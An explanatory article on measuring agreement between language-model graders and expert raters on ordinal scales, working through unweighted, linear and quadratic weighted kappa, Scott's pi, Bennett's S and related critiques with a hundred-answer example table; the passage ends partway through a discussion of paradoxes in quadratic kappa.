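# Weighted Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha for measuring agreement between language models and expert raters on ordinal scales

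## What does it mean for a language model and an expert to agree on an ordered scale?

Weighted Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha measure how closely raters agree when they grade the same items on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 4. Both began as tools for comparing human raters. Researchers now also use them to compare people with language models, because language models now grade much of the text that people used to grade.

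A language model that assigns grades to texts is a model grader; many papers call it an LLM judge or an autograder. Most of what it grades is the output of other language models. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces how this came about. Human judgment was the reference standard from the start, but people are slow and expensive, and the demand for grades became continuous once developers wanted scores during training and for large public leaderboards. Automatic metrics were the first substitute. BLEU and ROUGE score a translation or a summary by how much of its wording overlaps with a reference text. Such metrics are cheap and give the same result every time, but they need a task with a definable target, and good advice can be worded in many different ways. A language model can follow written grading instructions and apply them to large numbers of texts. Developers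 use the resulting grades to compare models, to filter machine-written training data, and as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that score well. The trained model can therefore pick up the grader's errors.

The usual way to check a model's grades is to have experts, meaning human raters who know the domain, grade a sample of the same texts, and then compare the two sets of grades. Experts are an imperfect standard because they also disagree with one another, but they are the best one available for most open-ended text. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis by Yang and colleagues of papers on language generation, which found that fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model grader explicitly validated it against human judgment.

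### Ordered categories

The standard vocabulary for scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts, so any two can be swapped. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in what is measured. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero.

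An ordinal scale has ordered categories, unlike a nominal scale, but does not guarantee equal spacing between them, as an interval scale does. Stevens's example is the hardness scale for minerals, which ranks them without showing how much harder one is than the next. Any renumbering that keeps the order would therefore work equally well.

Grades for written answers are nearly always ordinal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, gives the example of rating fluency as poor, fair, good or excellent, where the step from poor to fair may be wider or narrower than the step from good to excellent. Unequal steps can distort any arithmetic done on the grades. Suppose one pair of answers earns the grades 2 and 2, and another earns 1 and 3, so both pairs average 2. If the step from 2 to 3 is twice as wide as the step from 1 to 2, the 3 should count as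 4, and the second pair averages 2.5.

Stevens held that means on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he did not want to ban them, because they often lead to fruitful results. Similarly, according to the Stanford chapter, assuming equal steps is usually defensible when the categories are roughly evenly spaced and number at least five, one more than a four-point scale has.

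A comparison of ordinal grades can go wrong by treating them as unordered labels, which discards their order, or as numerical measurements, which assumes a spacing between grades that nobody has established. Weighted kappa and alpha both keep the order, and both require a decision about how much each step between grades should count.

### The hundred-answer table

In an invented example, an expert and a language model each grade the same 100 answers from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). An agreement table is a square grid that counts how often one rater chose category *i* while the other chose category *j*. Here the rows are the expert's grades and the columns are the model's.

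| | Model: 1 | Model: 2 | Model: 3 | Model: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert: 1** | 20 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| **Expert: 2** | 5 | 18 | 7 | 0 | 30 |
| **Expert: 3** | 0 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| **Expert: 4** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| **Total** | 25 | 32 | 28 | 15 | 100 |

The 8 in the top row, for example, is the number of answers that the expert graded 1 and the model graded 2. Both raters gave the same grade to the 20 + 18 + 15 + 10 = 63 answers on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Dividing 63 by the total of 100 answers gives an exact agreement of 0.63.

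The row and column totals, called the marginals, show how often each rater used each category. The expert gave 30 ones, 30 twos, 25 threes and 15 fours; the model gave 25, 32, 28 and 15. The two distributions are close, but the model's grades are slightly higher overall because it gave fewer ones. The cells off the diagonal show the same tendency, with the model grading higher than the expert on the 22 answers above the diagonal and lower on the 15 below it.

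### What exact agreement leaves out

Exact agreement is easy to compute and explain, and should appear in any report of a comparison. On its own it is a poor guide, partly because a grader can match the expert by chance. A program that gave every answer a 2 without reading any of them would match the expert on 30 of the 100 answers. If the expert had graded 80 of the answers 2, the same program would reach an exact agreement of 0.80, well above the 0.63 of a grader that reads them.

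Kappa and alpha both correct for chance by rescaling agreement so that 0 is the level expected if grades were unrelated to the items and 1 is perfect agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares model graders that check texts for safety problems. In several cases, particularly in one category of misuse, the graders gave the same verdict on a high percentage of items, but their chance-corrected agreement was near zero or negative. The risk of such a mismatch is greatest when one verdict is much more common than the others.

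Exact agreement also counts a miss by one category the same as a miss by three. In the hundred-answer table, 34 of the 37 misses are by one category and the other three are by two. If the diagonal stayed the same and every miss moved to the far end of its row, 15 answers would be off by three categories and 22 by two. Exact agreement would still be 0.63, even though the average distance between the two raters' grades would rise from 0.40 to 0.89 categories and the model would rate as excellent a third of the answers that the expert rated poor.

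A published case shows how much this can matter. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts checked three model graders, each responsible for a different score. On the one score with five levels, exact agreement was only 66.7%, against 89% and 92% for the other two, so it looks like the weak point of the system. But its quadratic kappa, a weighted kappa in which a disagreement costs the square of the number of categories between the two grades, was 0.84. That falls inside the range for pairs of experts on the same score, 0.74 to 0.90. Most of the misses must have been small. (The other two scores had unweighted kappas of 0.77 and 0.82, which are not directly comparable with a weighted one.)

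An agreement coefficient also doesn't show the direction of a grader's errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models judge whether answers to 600 hard questions were correct, under several prompts. Average accuracy was 96.5% and rarely changed much with the design of the grader. Leniency, which they define as the share of a grader's errors that come from passing a wrong answer, differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models. Two graders can therefore have almost the same accuracy while one mostly passes wrong answers and the other mostly fails correct ones. The full agreement table shows this difference, so it is worth printing next to any coefficient.

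### Same grades, same order, right grades

Two raters agree when they give the same grades, whereas a correlation measures association, which is whether they order the items alike, so that what one rater grades high the other also grades high. Near misses deserve some credit, but replacing exact agreement with a correlation would measure association instead of agreement.

The two raters' grades in the hundred-answer table are strongly associated. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of answers, there are 2,975 in which each rater gave the two answers different grades. The raters graded the same answer higher in 2,795 of those pairs, or 94%. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, is 0.79. Neither figure depends on the grades being equal, so a model that always marked one point too high could score perfectly on both.

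Researchers mistook correlation for agreement before language models were used as graders. *How to assess and compare inter-rater reliability, agreement and correlation of ratings* (Stolarova, Wolf and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers studying small children's vocabulary often concluded that two caregivers agreed because their ratings were correlated. It notes that two sets of ratings can correlate perfectly even if no pair of ratings is identical.

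For model graders, the difference between correlating with experts and agreeing with them is large enough to change conclusions. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) had 54 models grade 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right, and compared each model's grades with those of three experts. Thirty-six models correlated with the experts' average grade at 0.80 or above. Only 27 of those also passed a test based on Cohen's kappa, which required a model to agree with the individual experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another, or more closely.

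Reporting both an agreement coefficient and a rank correlation can also help to show why graders disagree. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, lists Krippendorff's alpha and a rank correlation side by side for three model graders. If the graders differed only in strictness, alpha would be low and the rank correlation high. The two figures were nearly identical, even on metrics where agreement was poor, so on those metrics the graders must have ordered the texts differently too.

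Validity is another separate matter, which concerns whether the grades capture the quality they are supposed to capture. The Stanford chapter gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable because its readings are consistent, but is still inaccurate. Model graders have errors of this sort, such as a preference for longer answers or for whichever answer comes first, and two graders with the same bias will agree with each other more because of it. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a case that fits this pattern. Two small open models had a rank correlation of 0.48 with each other but only 0.26 and 0.30 with human ratings, and both scored too high on average.

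Human raters can be consistent with one another and still judge something different from what experts judge. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 machine-written summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The same model grader correlated with the experts at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality, and with the crowdworkers at 0.03 to 0.07. The crowdworkers' ratings were not random, since each crowdworker predicted the rest of the crowd panel at 0.61 to 0.63. Their ratings varied with the source article, while the experts' ratings also varied with the system that had written the summary.

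Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right, and the comparison is imperfect because the experts had a second round in which they could see each other's first scores. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with general claims about a model's "agreement with humans". A coefficient describes agreement between a model and a particular set of raters. It is evidence of validity only to the extent that those raters' grades are right. In the hundred-answer table, the expert and the model could both be wrong about some of the 63 answers on which they agree.

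### What papers on model graders report

In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) surveyed 24 recent papers on model graders and coded each by the kind of output the grader produces and the statistics its developers report. Eleven of the papers fall under graded scores. For eight of those eleven, the practice they list is some form of correlation with human ratings, which measures association. They don't list weighted kappa for any of the eleven. The sample is small, and they don't present it as comprehensive, but it includes many of the best-known systems.

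Their main complaint is that the choice of metric depends on the type of scale and on how ties and abstentions are treated, but papers rarely state these choices. When a grader compares two answers and may declare a tie, a researcher can drop the ties or count them as a separate verdict, and the agreement figure changes accordingly. Rao and Callison-Burch show the effect of abstentions with a table of 100 judgments in which either rater could answer "cannot assess". Dropping every item with an abstention leaves 70 items and an exact agreement of 0.714. Counting abstentions as a "no" gives 0.700, and keeping them as a third category gives 0.600. A reader given only one of these figures cannot tell how the abstentions were treated.

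Rao and Callison-Burch also show that how much the choice of coefficient matters depends on the type of scale. When there are only two possible verdicts, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are equal, so reporting all three adds nothing. With three or more ordered grades, the correlations can differ. For ordinal scores such as 1-to-5 ratings, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend weighted kappa or another agreement coefficient that takes order into account. Krippendorff's alpha is one such coefficient when its measure of distance between grades reflects their order. Unlike weighted kappa, it can also handle more than two raters and missing grades.

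## How does Cohen's kappa correct for chance?

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced unweighted kappa in 1960, in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*. It ignores the order of the grades and treats every disagreement as equally bad, so it is rarely the best single figure for grades from 1 to 4. Weighted kappa extends it and uses the same idea to correct for chance, but the correction is easiest to understand in the unweighted version.

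### From exact agreement to kappa

Kappa is calculated from the observed agreement, Po, and the expected agreement, Pe. Po is the exact agreement, which is 0.63 in the hundred-answer table. Pe is the agreement the raters would reach on average if their grades were unrelated but each rater still used every grade as often as they actually did.

The expert gave a 1 to 30% of the answers and the model gave a 1 to 25%. If the two sets of grades were unrelated, both raters would give a 1 to 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the answers. Adding the same product for the other three grades gives

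Pe = 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.32 + 0.25 × 0.28 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.2635

The most that the raters could add to this is 1 − 0.2635 = 0.7365. They actually added 0.63 − 0.2635 = 0.3665. Kappa is the share of the possible gain that they achieved:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = 0.3665 / 0.7365 = 0.498

Kappa is also one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, or 1 − (1 − Po) / (1 − Pe). The expert and the model disagreed on 37 answers, and unrelated grades would disagree on 73.65 on average. The ratio is 0.502, so kappa is 0.498. Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha have the same form but measure disagreement differently.

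### Expected agreement as a shuffle

Pe is the proportion of matches expected if the model's 100 grades were shuffled and assigned to the answers at random. Shuffling keeps the model's 25 ones, 32 twos, 28 threes and 15 fours but removes any link between grades and answers. Each of the 30 answers that the expert graded 1 then has a 25% chance of getting a 1, which makes 7.5 matches on average. The twos add 9.6 matches, the threes 7 and the fours 2.25, for a total of 26.35 out of 100, so Pe is 0.2635.

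A single shuffle usually produces between 18 and 35 matches. The real grades produced 63, so they carry information about what the expert thought.

Some researchers estimate chance agreement by simulation instead of using the formula. *HumanVQA* (2026) compares the questions that AI models get right with those that people get right. For each model, it simulates 100 responders with exactly the same accuracy as the model but with errors in random places. It then divides the model's disagreement with the human consensus by the simulated responders' average disagreement with that consensus. With enough simulations, this ratio approximates 1 − kappa.

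### What 1, 0 and negative values mean

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 is the average result of the shuffle.

The program from the previous section that gives every answer a 2 has a kappa of 0, however often it matches the expert. Shuffling its hundred identical grades doesn't change them, so Po and Pe are equal. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a less obvious example, in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects but their ratings are statistically independent, so their kappa is also 0.

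A negative kappa means that the raters match less often than shuffled grades would. A value slightly below 0 may be noise, but a clearly negative one suggests a systematic error, such as a model misreading the instructions and treating 1 as the best grade. Reversing the model's grades in the hundred-answer table leaves 12 matches and a kappa of −0.17.

This number looks mild for a grader that reverses the scale because the lowest possible kappa for a given set of marginals is usually well above −1. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives this minimum as −Pe / (1 − Pe), the value for raters who never match. For the original marginals of the hundred-answer table, the minimum is −0.36.

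### The ceiling on kappa

Two raters cannot reach a kappa of 1 if their marginals differ. The expert gave 30 ones and the model gave 25, so at most 25 answers can have a 1 from both. Adding the smaller count for each grade gives at most 25 + 30 + 25 + 15 = 95 matches. The highest possible kappa with these marginals is therefore (0.95 − 0.2635) / 0.7365 = 0.93.

Cohen proposed dividing kappa by its maximum, which would raise the value here from 0.50 to 0.53. Few researchers do this. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), which compares agreement coefficients on a million two-by-two tables, found that the adjustment seems to make kappa a worse estimator overall. It is also a bad idea in principle for checking a model grader. The maximum is below 1 because the model gave fewer ones than the expert did, and the check should count that leniency against the model.

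Marginals can also force raters to agree on some answers. Two raters who each pass 90 of 100 answers must agree on at least 80 of them. *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* (2020) argues that kappa does not sufficiently control for this forced agreement.

### Other definitions of chance

Kappa's way of calculating expected agreement is one of several in use. Artstein and Poesio compare kappa with two older coefficients, Scott's pi (1955) and Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S (1954). All three use the formula (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) and assume that chance grades are independent of each other. They differ only in how often they assume a rater would use each grade by chance.

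Kappa calculates Pe from each rater's own marginals. Scott's pi pools the two raters' grades and uses the pooled marginals for both. In the hundred-answer table the pooled shares are 27.5%, 31%, 26.5% and 15%, and Pe is the sum of their squares. Bennett's S assumes that every grade is equally likely, so with four grades Pe is 1/4.

| Coefficient | Chance use of the grades | Pe | Hundred-answer table | Same expert, model always one point too high |
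|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted kappa | Each rater's own marginals | 0.26350 | 0.498 | −0.10 |
| Scott's pi | Pooled marginals | 0.26445 | 0.497 | −0.15 |
| Bennett's S | All grades equally likely | 0.25000 | 0.507 | −0.13 |

The choice makes almost no difference to the hundred-answer table, because the two raters have similar marginals and both use all four grades fairly evenly.

Pi equals kappa when both raters use each grade equally often, so that their marginals are identical, and is lower otherwise. The last column of the table shows a model that adds one point to each of the expert's grades, up to a maximum of 4, so the two agree only on the 15 items the expert graded 4. Pi is lower than kappa here because kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own marginals, while pi uses the average of the two.

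*Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of language models as graders, prefers pi for this reason. It argues that average differences between raters are part of what an agreement study is meant to measure, so the chance term should not adjust for them. This is a good argument when the model should reproduce the expert's standards. In practice, the two coefficients differ little unless the model is quite lenient or strict.

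S diverges from both when the raters use some grades much more than others. Artstein and Poesio describe two raters who each put 95% of items in the same one of two categories. Their marginals give a Pe of 0.905, so an observed agreement of 0.90 is slightly worse than chance. S still uses a Pe of 0.5, so its value is 0.80.

S also has the flaw that it rises when the scale has extra categories that nobody uses, which its users can exploit, perhaps without noticing. If the same 100 answers had the same grades on a nominal scale of 1 to 10, with 5 to 10 unused, S would rise from 0.51 to 0.59. Kappa and pi would not change.

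### The objection that raters do not guess this way

*A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) sets out assumptions under which kappa is exactly what people often take it to be, the share of answers that the raters judged rather than guessed. The assumptions are that both raters recognize the correct grade for a share s of the answers and guess independently on the rest, using each grade as often as it occurs among the answers they recognize. They then agree on all the recognized answers and on a fraction Pe of the guesses, so Po = s + (1 − s) × Pe. Solving for s gives the formula for kappa.

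In the hundred-answer table, this would mean that the expert and the model both graded about 50 answers correctly without guessing, guessed on the other 50, and matched by luck on 13 of those.

That is hard to believe of either of them. An expert who is unsure how to grade an answer is usually choosing between neighboring grades, such as 2 and 3, rather than picking at random from the whole scale. Of the 37 disagreements in the hundred-answer table, 34 are by one category, whereas random guessing would make only about 21 of them that small.

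The statistician Jeroen de Mast raised the general form of this objection in *Agreement and Kappa-Type Indices* (2007). Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015), in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, develop it in three steps:

- Nobody makes "chance measurements". They are hypothetical, so any claim about how often they would fall in each category is arbitrary, and it is hard to see why blind ratings would happen to have the same distribution as real ones.
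- Chance ratings are supposed to carry no information about the items. But kappa takes their distribution from the real ratings, which depend on how common each category really is among the items.
- When researchers compare two rating procedures, each procedure gets a correction based on its own marginals. The two kappas therefore have different zero points.

Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, accepts that random rating gives a kappa of 0. But Pe is the agreement expected if all raters rate at random, and once a study has ruled that out, he argues that it is unclear what any other value of kappa means. He considers kappa useful for testing whether agreement is above chance, which he calls a minor concern, but inadequate for measuring how much agreement there is.

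His main evidence is a comparison of two ways in which a pair of doctors might diagnose a disorder. In the first, they recognize 80% of cases with certainty and guess on the others in proportion to how common the disorder is, which gives a kappa of 0.80. In the second, every diagnosis has an 80% chance of being right, and kappa is at most 0.36. Part of this gap comes from a difference in accuracy, because lucky guesses bring the first pair to 90% correct when half the patients are ill. But two doctors who each had a 90% chance of being right on every patient would still only reach a kappa of 0.64. So equally accurate raters can have quite different kappas, depending on whether their errors are concentrated in a few hard cases.

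### Evidence on how raters guess

A few studies have tested the guessing assumption, with unfavorable results. Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996), in *The Meaning of Kappa*, used data from a pathologist who had rated 70 prostate biopsies three times each for the presence of cancer. Kappa was 0.79. With three ratings per specimen, Guggenmoos-Holzmann could estimate how the pathologist guessed instead of assuming it, and the estimated share of systematic judgments fell to 0.65. The pathologist apparently called unclear specimens positive only 18% of the time, compared with 64% for clear ones. This evidence is weak, because the 0.65 has a standard error of 0.20 and the test only narrowly rejected kappa's assumption.

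*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger experiment. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, and the researchers resampled 9,950 pairs of their ratings into 384 sessions that varied in difficulty, number of categories and skew. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could estimate how much of the agreement was luck. Agreement by luck averaged 0.13, while kappa's estimate of it, Pe, averaged 0.57.

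That comparison is a little unfair to kappa, because Pe is the agreement that would occur if every rating were a guess. If raters guess on only some items, the agreement due to luck is (1 − kappa) × Pe, which equals Po − kappa. In the experiment this averaged 0.685 − 0.240 = 0.445, still more than three times the observed figure. S was much more accurate, averaging 0.556 against a true reliability of 0.555. Two thirds of the sessions had skewed categories, which lower kappa but not S, so the gap would be smaller if ratings were spread more evenly across categories.

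Whether these results justify replacing kappa with S depends partly on how raters guess. Moss (2023), in *Measuring Agreement Using Guessing Models and Knowledge Coefficients*, works out when each coefficient is correct. If all raters guess in the same way, kappa is correct when guesses follow the true distribution of the categories, and S is correct when guesses are uniform. In Moss's simulations, S was generally more robust than kappa.

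However, Moss only considers tasks in which one rating is definitely true, such as a diagnosis, and explicitly excludes tasks like reviewing films. Grading an open-ended answer from 1 to 4 is probably between these two kinds of task. A uniform guess over four ordered grades is also no more plausible than a guess that follows the marginals.

### Does kappa need a theory of guessing?

The best defense of kappa is that it doesn't depend on how the two raters arrived at their grades. A researcher shuffles the model's grades afterwards, and doesn't have to assume that the model would give 25 ones if it graded blindly, because it did give 25 ones. On this reading, a kappa of 0.498 means that the model disagrees with the expert about half as often as it would if its grades were shuffled at random.

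This answers de Mast's complaint that no plausible mechanism would produce chance ratings. Erdmann and colleagues end up close to the same position. They advise against reading kappa as agreement corrected for chance, but accept it as a measure of reliability: the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the items. (Their version of kappa uses pooled marginals, like Scott's pi.)

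The defense gives 0.498 a clear but modest meaning, and it does not rebut Uebersax's criticism. The figure is not the share of answers that the model understood, and it does not show whether the errors are concentrated in a few hard answers or spread across all of them. Where the true category is known, Erdmann and colleagues recommend dropping kappa and reporting how often the rater identifies each category correctly. The same breakdown is still useful when the reference is an expert's grades rather than the truth. In the hundred-answer table, the model matched the expert on 67% of the ones, 60% of the twos, 60% of the threes and 67% of the fours.

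It also doesn't solve the problem of different zero points, because each model's grades are shuffled with that model's own marginals. How much this matters depends on the expert's marginals, since Pe is their average, weighted by how often the model uses each grade. In the hundred-answer table, Pe must lie between 0.15 and 0.30, whatever the model does. Any model with an exact agreement of 0.63 would therefore have a kappa between 0.47 and 0.56, so a gap of a few hundredths between two models could come entirely from their marginals. If the expert had given one grade to 80 of the answers and another to only 5, Pe could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.80, and comparing two models by their kappas alone would be much riskier.

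## How do linear weights work, and when are they better than quadratic weights?

Unweighted kappa ignores the order of the grades. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, solved this by giving each cell of the agreement table a weight, which is the penalty for that disagreement. The researcher chooses the weights. On ordinal scales, nearly everyone uses linear weights, based on the distance between the two grades, or quadratic weights, based on the square of that distance. In the hundred-answer table, switching from linear to quadratic weights raises kappa from 0.65 to 0.78.

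### The cost of a disagreement

Weighted kappa is one minus a ratio of disagreements:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (expected weighted disagreement)

When one rater chooses category *i* and the other chooses category *j*, the penalty is |*i* − *j*| with linear weights and (*i* − *j*)² with quadratic weights. The observed disagreement is the average penalty per answer, and the expected disagreement is the average penalty after shuffling the model's grades, as with unweighted kappa.

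Only the distance between the grades matters for these costs, so a short table contains everything needed for the calculation:

| Distance between the grades | Answers observed | Answers expected after a shuffle | Linear cost | Quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 26.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 34 | 41.45 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 23.95 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.25 | 3 | 9 |

With linear weights, the 100 answers have a total cost of 34 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 40, or 0.40 per answer. With quadratic weights, the total is 34 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 46, or 0.46 per answer. The same sums for the shuffled grades give 1.141 and 2.115. Therefore

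linear kappa = 1 − 0.40 / 1.141 = 0.649

quadratic kappa = 1 − 0.46 / 2.115 = 0.783

Some textbooks and programs use agreement weights instead of disagreement weights. On a four-point scale, ratings one category apart get an agreement weight of 0.67 with linear weights and 0.89 with quadratic weights, and ratings three categories apart get 0 with both. Kappa is the same either way, because multiplying every disagreement weight by the same number doesn't change the ratio of observed to expected disagreement.

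Vanbelle points out in *A New Interpretation of the Weighted Kappa Coefficients* that linear kappa is simple to interpret, as the proportion by which the average distance between two raters is smaller than chance would produce. The expert and the model are 0.40 categories apart on average, compared with 1.141 if the grades were unrelated to the answers. The actual distance is 35% of the chance distance, so linear kappa is 0.65. Quadratic kappa makes the same comparison with squared distances, which is harder to put into words. Vanbelle describes quadratic kappa as a measure of how tightly the disagreements cluster around zero.

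### Why quadratic kappa is usually higher

If no miss is larger than one category, quadratic kappa must be higher than linear kappa, and linear kappa must be higher than unweighted kappa. Warrens (2012), in *Cohen's quadratically weighted kappa is higher than linearly weighted kappa*, proves this for any scale with at least three categories. A miss by one category counts as 1 under all three weightings, so the observed disagreement is the same. But shuffled grades also produce larger misses, which count more under linear weights and still more under quadratic weights. This raises the expected disagreement, and therefore kappa.

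Most real tables contain a few larger disagreements, but quadratic kappa is usually still higher than linear kappa. In an example from Warrens, two observers rated the degree of handicap of 100 patients on a six-category scale. Their ratings were within one category of each other for nearly all patients, and linear kappa was 0.780 while quadratic kappa was 0.907. Van Oest (2023) reports in *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter* that quadratic kappa was higher in 19 of 20 published tables for which Warrens had calculated both.

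Quadratic kappa is higher than linear kappa when raters avoid large misses more successfully than small ones, compared with chance. In the hundred-answer table, misses by one category are 82% as common as chance would predict, misses by two are only 13% as common, and misses by three don't occur. The opposite happens in a table that Cohen used as an example, in which two psychiatrists sorted patients into three diagnoses of increasing seriousness. Vanbelle reports unweighted, linear and quadratic kappas of 0.49, 0.47 and 0.45 for this table. Kappa falls because the psychiatrists cut small misses to about half of the chance level, but large ones only to about 60%.

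A higher quadratic kappa therefore does not mean that the grader or the coefficient is better. For this reason, *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables* (Warrens, 2013) suggests applying stricter criteria to quadratic kappa than to unweighted kappa.

Linear and quadratic weights belong to a family in which the penalty for a disagreement is the distance between the two grades raised to some power. A higher power reduces the penalty for small disagreements relative to large ones. In the hundred-answer table, kappa is 0.57 with the square root of the distance, 0.65 with the distance, 0.78 with its square and 0.87 with its cube. Van Oest warns that researchers can abuse lenient weights to obtain artificially high agreement. Here, choosing the cube over the square root would raise kappa by 0.30 for the same grades.

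### Linear kappa is an average over yes/no decisions

People often use grades from 1 to 4 to make a yes/no decision, such as whether an answer is good enough to show to a customer. A four-point scale has three possible cutoffs for that decision. Each cutoff turns the hundred-answer table into a two-by-two table with its own kappa, which is the same under every weighting because there are only two categories.

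| Yes/no question | Observed disagreements | Expected disagreements | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the grade above 1? | 15 | 40.0 | 0.625 |
| Is the grade above 2? | 15 | 48.6 | 0.691 |
| Is the grade above 3? | 10 | 25.5 | 0.608 |
| All three together | 40 | 114.1 | 0.649 |

The bottom row equals linear kappa because the distance between two grades is the number of cutoffs between them. If the expert gives a 1 and the model gives a 3, they disagree about whether the grade is above 1 and whether it is above 2. These two disagreements match the linear penalty of 2. Adding up the disagreements over the three questions therefore gives the total linear penalty, for both the real and the shuffled grades.

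Vanbelle and Albert discovered this relationship in 2009. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, gives a shorter proof and shows that linear kappa is therefore the average of the yes/no kappas, each weighted by its expected disagreement. Here, that average is (0.40 × 0.625 + 0.486 × 0.691 + 0.255 × 0.608) / 1.141 = 0.649.

Quadratic kappa lacks this property. Its value of 0.783 is higher than the kappa for any of the three pass/fail questions, so a reader who uses it to judge how well the model would make a pass/fail decision will be too optimistic wherever the pass mark is. I think this is the best practical argument for linear weights for a developer choosing a grader for a filter.

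An average can also hide low agreement on one of the yes/no questions. In Warrens's worked example, two pathologists each sorted 118 tissue slides into five categories, from negative to invasive cancer. Their exact agreement (0.63) and their unweighted, linear and quadratic kappas (0.50, 0.65 and 0.78) happen to equal those of the expert and the model in the hundred-answer table. But their yes/no kappas range from 0.46 to 0.78, compared with 0.61 to 0.69 for the expert and the model. The lowest is for whether the cancer had begun to invade the surrounding tissue, which one pathologist saw in 24% of the slides and the other in only 8%. None of the three coefficients for the whole scale shows this, so it is worth reporting the yes/no kappas too.

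### Quadratic kappa is a share of variance

The case for quadratic weights starts from treating the grades as numbers. The average squared difference between two sets of grades has a standard breakdown:

average squared difference = expert's variance + model's variance + (difference in means)² − 2 × covariance

The variance measures how spread out a rater's grades are, and the covariance measures how far the two raters' grades rise and fall together. Shuffling the model's grades leaves the means and variances alone but brings the covariance to zero on average. The expected disagreement is therefore the sum of the first three terms, and the formula for kappa simplifies to

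quadratic kappa = 2 × covariance / (expert's variance + model's variance + (difference in means)²)

In the hundred-answer table, the expert's grades have a mean of 2.25 and a variance of 1.0875, the model's have a mean of 2.33 and a variance of 1.0211, and the covariance is 0.8275. These values give a kappa of 1.655 / 2.115 = 0.783, as before.

Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973 that quadratic kappa can be read as an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variance in a set of ratings comes from real differences between the items. This connects quadratic kappa to the theory of measurement error and is a good reason to use quadratic weights if the grades will later be averaged or entered into a regression.

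The coefficients in this family differ in how they treat one rater being stricter than the other. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) uses a version that leaves the difference in means out of the formula above. This version is never lower than quadratic kappa or higher than the Pearson correlation. In the hundred-answer table, all three coefficients are between 0.782 and 0.786 because the raters have similar means and variances.

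Quadratic kappa falls slowly as the means move apart, because squaring shrinks a difference smaller than one category. If the model's average grade had been half a category above the expert's, with the same variances and covariance, quadratic kappa would still have been 0.70.

### A model that always marks one point too high

Suppose an expert gives the grades 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and a model always grades one point higher. The Pearson correlation is then 1, and exact agreement is 0.

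Every answer is off by one category, so its distance and squared distance are both 1. If the answers were shuffled, the average distance would be 11/9, or 1.22, and the average squared distance would be 21/9, or 2.33. Linear kappa is therefore 1 − 9/11 = 0.18, and quadratic kappa is 1 − 9/21 = 0.57. Unweighted kappa is −0.29.

Whether 0.57 is too high depends on how the grades will be used. The model ranks the answers perfectly but grades each one exactly one point too high. This doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to rank answers or who plans to recalibrate the model, but every grade is wrong if used without adjustment. The yes/no kappas are 0 for "above 1" and "above 3", since the model never gives a 1 and the expert never gives a 4, and 0.40 for "above 2". For a researcher who plans to use the grades unadjusted, a linear kappa of 0.18 is a much better warning than a quadratic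 kappa of 0.57.

### Matches that leave quadratic kappa unchanged

Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, found a stranger property. He constructed three tables for a three-category scale that are identical except for the number of items that both raters put in the middle category:

| Matches on the middle category | Exact agreement | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
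|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.448 | 0.344 | 0.500 |
| 21 | 0.680 | 0.477 | 0.500 |
| 71 | 0.840 | 0.541 | 0.500 |

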